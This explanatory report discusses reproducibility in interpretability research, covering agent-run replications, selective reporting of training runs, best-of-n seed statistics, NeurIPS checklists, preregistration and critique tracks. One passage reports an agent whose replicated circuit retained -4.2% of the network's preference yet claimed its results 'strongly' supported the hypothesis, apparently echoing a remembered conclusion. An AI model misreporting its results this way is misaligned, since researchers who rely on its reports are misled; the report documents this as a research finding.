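In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns interpretability studies and checks whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the findings extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 studies: ten in which other agents had tried to replicate published findings, ten in which agents had explored open questions, and ten by human researchers. More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check. This is less serious than it sounds, because a study failed a check if it failed in any of three attempts, and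 some checks concerned minor matters such as repetitive code.

In one serious failure, an agent tried to replicate a well-known circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence. Tested by itself, a good circuit should retain nearly 100% of the full network's preference for the right name. The agent's circuit retained −4.2%, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name, but the agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it remembered from its training data.

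Already knowing the published answer is a particular danger when replicating well-known results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. Its answers often matched the published ones. But when they asked the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, about the recipient circuit without letting it run experiments, the model listed the components and their roles from memory.

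To test whether the agent was using its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, but hardly changed at lower levels. The agent was therefore not relying on memory alone, although memory may have helped it at those lower levels.

The published explanation may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word or word fragment. Haklay and colleagues tested this on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous word or fragment only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the published label would have lost marks for correctly disagreeing with it.

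The Clock is now so well documented that an agent asked to explain a modular-addition network could easily name it without examining the network. A fairer test would give the agent several networks, including some that had learned another procedure or memorized the addition table, and see whether it could tell them apart.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes an agent system built for interpretability research and tests it on claims from 16 recent papers. Human and AI judges rated the agent's reproductions on criteria including choice of method, execution (92.2%) and analysis of the results (86.5%). These scores rate the agent's work and don't measure how many of the original explanations were correct.

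### What a replication costs

Computing time is seldom the main obstacle to replicating experiments on small networks. Reveron-Fonseca retrained six networks on a laptop. Large surveys need more computing time. Madsen and Johansen's 4,800 experiments, at about six hours each, would take more than three years on a single processor core, or four days on 300 cores. Even for the larger networks in *RECLAIM*, an attempt cost $12.21 on average, and the failed attempts used only 29% of their available computing time.

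The analyst's time is harder to reduce. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to check one piece of research, and often more than three when the code came from human researchers. Agents can shorten some of this work. In a small randomized experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people working with an agent reran published analyses in about half the time.

Rerunning an analysis is easier than showing how often training produces a given algorithm. Supporting the claim that at least 95% of runs learn it takes 59 successes in a row, or about 30 hours of work if each network takes half an hour to inspect. Automating the inspection saves time only once someone has a good explanation to check for. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could check a network in under a second after they had worked out what to look for.

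## What papers report and what they leave out

Someone who retrains a published network once and sees it fail needs to know the original researchers' failure rate, which the paper may omit. Researchers usually train more networks than they describe, and they rarely choose at random which ones to describe.

### How selection enters

The simplest form of selection is dropping failed runs. If three of ten runs learn the claimed algorithm and a researcher discards five of the others as "not converged", the reported rate rises from three in ten to three in five. Excluding failed runs is legitimate when the question concerns only successful networks and the paper discloses the exclusion. Zhong and colleagues, for example, stated that they counted Clocks and Pizzas only among successful networks.

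Some experimental designs omit failures automatically. For example, the benchmark by Mistry and colleagues records one result for the iNALU no matter how many times the unit restarts itself.

Researchers can also show only their best seed or analyse only their cleanest network. Working out an algorithm from the weights takes hours, so it is natural to start with the network whose patterns are easiest to read. In the study of permutation networks by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 55 of 100 networks fitted the proposed explanation. Someone who looked at five such networks and wrote up only the clearest would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one that fitted, and readers would not have learned that 45% of the networks did not fit.

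Tuning on the final test is harder to notice. Suppose a researcher tries 20 learning rates, one run each, and keeps the one with the best accuracy on long inputs. If the learning rate makes no difference and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best run will score about 9 points above the average. New runs at the chosen learning rate would remove this advantage.

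The last kind of selection happens between papers. If ten groups each train one network on a task where 31% of runs succeed, about three will succeed. If only those three publish, the literature will contain three successes in three attempts.

### The best of ten runs

That 31% is the success rate Madsen and Johansen measured for the NALU's multiplication sub-unit. The chance that at least one of ten such runs succeeds is

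1 − (1 − 0.31)¹⁰ = 0.976

or about 98%. Their newer multiplication unit passed in 98% of single runs, and for that unit a success in ten attempts is practically certain. A paper that showed the best of ten runs for each would nearly always present them as equally good, although one works three times as often as the other.

Selecting the best run is more misleading when the methods get different numbers of attempts. Suppose a new method and an older one both succeed in 31% of runs, and a researcher trains the new one ten times and the old one once. There is a 67% chance (0.976 × 0.69) that the new method appears to work and the old one doesn't. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, therefore recommends that researchers describe how they tuned their own method and that they tune the comparison methods in the same way.

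The choice of summary matters even if nobody drops a run. Imagine ten networks whose accuracies on long inputs are 100%, 100%, 100%, 12%, 8%, 5%, 3%, 2%, 0% and 0%. A paper could describe them in several ways:

| Summary | Result | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 100% | The network solves the task |
| Mean | 33% | The network gets a third of the answers right |
| Mean and standard deviation | 33% ± 46 points | Accuracy could be anywhere from −13% to 79% |
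| Runs with every answer right | 3 of 10 | Training sometimes finds a complete solution |

All four summaries are correct, but no run scored within 20 points of the mean. The number of successful runs is the most useful summary for a claim about a learned algorithm, although with ten runs the 95% interval for the success rate is still 11% to 60%. Printing all ten scores takes one line and lets readers calculate any of these summaries themselves.

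### When the best run is the right one to report

The best run is the relevant one for a claim that an architecture can learn an algorithm. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. They compared the architectures with the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks such tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to carry them out. For each score, they used ten seeds and reported the highest result instead of the average, because it better indicates whether an architecture is "capable of learning the right algorithm at all". They put the means and variances in an appendix.

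They also report that standard recurrent networks and transformers fail to generalize above the lowest level of the hierarchy. The best score is a stricter test of a claim of failure than the mean, because even the best run has to fail. But ten seeds can easily miss a rare success, such as the few Neural GPU runs that could handle long carries.

A later benchmark reports both kinds of summary and uses them for different questions. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, trained networks to judge whether a string of symbols follows a rule. The training strings had at most 40 symbols and the test strings up to 500. To find out what an architecture tends to learn, they report the mean and standard deviation of ten runs. To find out what it can learn, they report the best of 40 runs. These are the accuracies for two of their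 18 rules, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Rule | Architecture | Mean of 10 runs | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last symbols are the same | Transformer | 99% ± 1 | 100% |
| | Simple recurrent network | 60% ± 20 | 100% |
| | LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory cell) | 83% ± 22 | 100% |
| Odd number of 1s | Transformer | 56% ± 3 | 60% |
| | Simple recurrent network | 71% ± 24 | 100% |
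| | LSTM | 90% ± 20 | 100% |

On the first rule, the best runs are identical but the means are far apart. Part of the gap between the columns also comes from a difference in validation data, the examples used to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. In the best-run experiments, the validation data included strings of up to 80 symbols, which gave the training procedure some information about longer inputs.

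The means in this table also involve some selection. Butoi and colleagues tried four versions of the training objective and openly report, for each architecture and rule, only the one with the highest mean accuracy on the test set. If the four objectives were equally good and the standard deviation between runs were 20 points, picking the best of four ten-run means would add about 6.5 points on average. With a standard deviation of 1 point it would add 0.3, so the choice favours architectures whose results vary more. New runs with the chosen objective would correct this, but a second test set wouldn't fully do so, because the winning runs may have trained well by luck.

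*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best of ten seeds in its experiments on artificial data, "since our theory is constructive". The paper studies sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another network's internal activity using many units, only a few of which are active at once. It proves when a group of these units can pick out exactly the examples of a concept, and illustrates this with autoencoders trained on the artificial data. For one concept surrounded by others, the score rose from 0.405 with a single unit to 0.887 with seven, where 1 would mean that the units picked out every example of the concept and nothing else.

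Zhang and colleagues note that their theorems show which concepts suitable weights can represent, not whether training finds those weights. The best seed's score adds evidence that training got fairly close at least once. Anyone planning to train a single autoencoder would want the mean and spread of all ten scores, not just the best one. In a separate analysis of how the learned concepts nest inside one another, Zhang and colleagues pooled the autoencoders from every seed to capture their diversity. Pooling is the better choice there because that analysis concerns what training typically produces.

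When a paper reports only its best seed, people who cite it can easily change "can learn" to "learns." Stating the number of attempts beside the best score makes that mistake less likely.

### What NeurIPS asks authors to report

NeurIPS (2026) requires every paper in its main track to include a checklist on reproducibility and ethics. NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question, and reviewers take the answers into account. The NeurIPS template for 2026 contains four questions that bear directly on training runs:

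| Subject | What authors have to say | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | How they chose the settings and split the data | How many settings they tried |
| Error bars | What varies between the measurements, such as the initial weights, and how they calculated the bars | How many runs failed |
| Code | Whether they provide code and data, with exact commands | The code itself, unless it is central to the contribution |
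| Computing resources | The cost of each run, and whether the project used more computing than the paper's experiments | The outcomes of the extra runs |

Only the last question mentions failed experiments, as one possible reason for the extra computing. An author could answer it fully by reporting that the project used three times the reported computing time, without revealing that seven runs in ten had failed. NeurIPS also sets no minimum number of seeds. An author could average the three best runs out of ten, draw correct error bars around that average and truthfully answer yes to the question about error bars.

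The guidance on error bars fits experiments on learned algorithms in one respect, because it warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as the bar from −13% to 79% in the example of ten runs. It doesn't recommend reporting the number of successes instead.

Answering no is acceptable if the authors justify it, and NeurIPS lists the cost of computing as one good reason. The answers vary widely. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers no and reports single runs, on the grounds that training a large language model repeatedly is often prohibitively expensive. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the average and the best of three seeds without error bars. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) names the seed as the source of variation and explains what changes with it. It also checks its intervals on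 simulated data, where the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200.

The cost argument is reasonable for large language models, but it seldom applies to a network that trains in minutes on a laptop.

Three answers can't show how common each practice is. The best measurement of compliance, the audit by Iversen and colleagues, covers only code. NeurIPS publishes the completed checklists with the papers, so researchers could compare the answers about error bars with what the papers contain.

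Authors may worry that reviewers will hold a list of failed runs against them. NeurIPS acknowledges this fear in its question about limitations, which also asks authors to consider whether they tested a claim with only a few runs. It tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, but an author with a 30% success rate has reason to doubt that reviewers will follow that instruction.

### Preregistration

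One proposed remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a plan before running the experiment. For a learned algorithm, the plan would state the number of runs, the success criterion, the rule for choosing which networks to analyse, and the measurements that would count as evidence for the algorithm. Readers could then check the paper against the plan for missing runs or changed thresholds.

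Preregistration is easy to evade with small networks, because a researcher can train a hundred of them overnight and register the plan after seeing the results. A partial solution is for the plan to take its seeds from a public lottery draw the following week, so that nobody could have tried them in advance. The researcher could still have tuned the settings on other seeds, but that wouldn't bias an estimate of how often those settings work.

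A more basic objection to preregistration is that interpretability research is exploratory. Before examining a network, researchers often don't know which algorithm to look for, and a fixed plan might stop them from following up something unexpected. This is a good argument against registering the first study of a task, but a much weaker one once someone has proposed an algorithm and the question is how often it occurs. In the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, for example, the two sides used different training settings and measures. They could have agreed in advance on the settings, the number of networks and the result that would identify a Clock.

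A success threshold set in advance might prove too strict because of rounding errors. Researchers should then be able to change it, provided they report the results under both thresholds.

### Venues for negative results

Preregistration does little for results that nobody publishes. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a category for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. To qualify, the result has to change how researchers approach an important question and contradict a popular belief, and the paper has to analyse the failure rather than just report that an experiment didn't work.

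There are good reasons to require that a negative result be surprising. Training can fail in many ways, often because of bugs, and a conference that accepted every failure would publish little else. Madsen and Johansen's results for the NALU might well qualify, because researchers believed that the unit learned arithmetic reliably. But the requirement also affects which failures get reported. If nobody has a strong opinion about whether a network can learn some task, a paper showing that 100 runs failed would probably not qualify, and the next group would try the same thing.

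The new reproducibility track at NeurIPS is more open in this respect, but it covers only published claims, so a researcher whose own new idea failed can't use it. Its papers also appear in the journal that reviews them rather than in the NeurIPS proceedings, which may make the track less attractive to people who need a NeurIPS publication for their careers.

Most failed runs belong in the paper that reports the successful ones, rather than in a separate paper. They can go in an appendix, which NeurIPS doesn't count toward its nine-page limit.

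### A track for refutations

Some misleading papers report results that others can reproduce. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that machine learning conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would also cover such papers. A critique could accept a paper's measurements but challenge its interpretation, as Stander and colleagues did when they confirmed the patterns in permutation networks but rejected the matrix explanation. The conference would link each critique to the paper it criticizes.

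Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conference reviewers, who have only a few weeks, often lack the time to find a deep flaw. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. Conferences also have no editorial board that can attach a correction afterwards, so critics turn to blogs and social media, where nobody reviews the criticism and many readers never see it. One critique published in a peer-reviewed online journal has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal.

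One objection to a separate track for critiques is that the main tracks already publish important ones, one of which won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques have a harder time in review because many reviewers don't care about the criticized work and a few are connected to it. Another worry is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues would require critiques to address central claims and would let the original authors respond.

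Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention critics of a defence against manipulated images who had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. The proposal's account of the grid-cell dispute also calls for caution, because it presents the matter as settled and says that researchers inserted the grid patterns into their networks "in subtle ways". Rylan Schaeffer, the proposal's first author, also led the critique in that dispute, and the other side published a serious reply. A reader of the proposal alone would not learn this. If a conference creates such a track, it should publish the reply next to the critique.

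Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the NeurIPS track for position papers. Even if conferences adopt it, reviewers would judge a critique partly by how influential the criticized paper is, so most small studies of learned algorithms would never receive a critique. A critic also can't recover failed runs that the original researchers didn't record.

### A full account of runs

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* lists the number of runs, the seeds and the hardware among the minimum that a paper should state, and recording them takes little effort. For a claim about a learned algorithm, "the number of runs" could mean the number that the researcher started, finished or analysed, so a full account gives all three.

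Suppose a researcher trains networks to add modulo 113 and counts a run as successful if the final network gets all 12,769 pairs right. The account could look like this:

| Stage | Runs | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 12 | Used to choose the learning rate, not counted below |
| Started | 100 | Seeds 0 to 99 |
| Crashed | 4 | Power cut |
| Excluded | 2 | Wrong data file, noticed before measuring accuracy |
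| Failed | 63 | At least one wrong answer, including 5 runs where the error grew without limit |
| Succeeded | 31 | All 12,769 answers right |
| Analysed | 10 | The successful runs with the lowest seeds |
| Matched the proposed algorithm | 7 | Two used another procedure, one was unclear |

Crashes and failures need separate rows in the results table. A power cut is not evidence about the network, and the researcher could rerun the affected seeds. An error that grows without limit may also stop the program, but it results from training, so it counts as a failure. Exclusions are safest when the researcher decides on them before seeing how well the network did. A unit that restarts itself would need another row for the number of restarts.

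Consecutive seeds make missing runs easier to spot. If a list of seeds from 0 to 99 omits 17, a reader can ask what happened to that run. Zhang and colleagues list ten seeds, including 0, 1, 42 and 3407. Others can repeat those runs, but they can't tell from the list whether any other seeds were run.

A reader can calculate from this account that 31 of the 94 valid runs succeeded, or 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 43%. The six crashed or excluded runs hardly matter here, though 40 would matter a great deal. If all six had failed, the success rate would be 31%, and if all six had succeeded, it would be 37%.

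Choosing the successful runs with the lowest seeds prevents the researcher from picking the cleanest networks. Seven of the ten matched, so an estimated 23% of all valid runs (33% × 70%) learned the proposed algorithm. Multiplying the upper ends of the two intervals, 43% and 89%, still gives only 38%. These results are evidence that training can produce the algorithm but usually doesn't. If the researcher had reported only the clearest of the seven networks, with its perfect accuracy and a detailed analysis of its weights, every statement in the paper could have been true, but readers couldn't have told whether training usually produces the algorithm.
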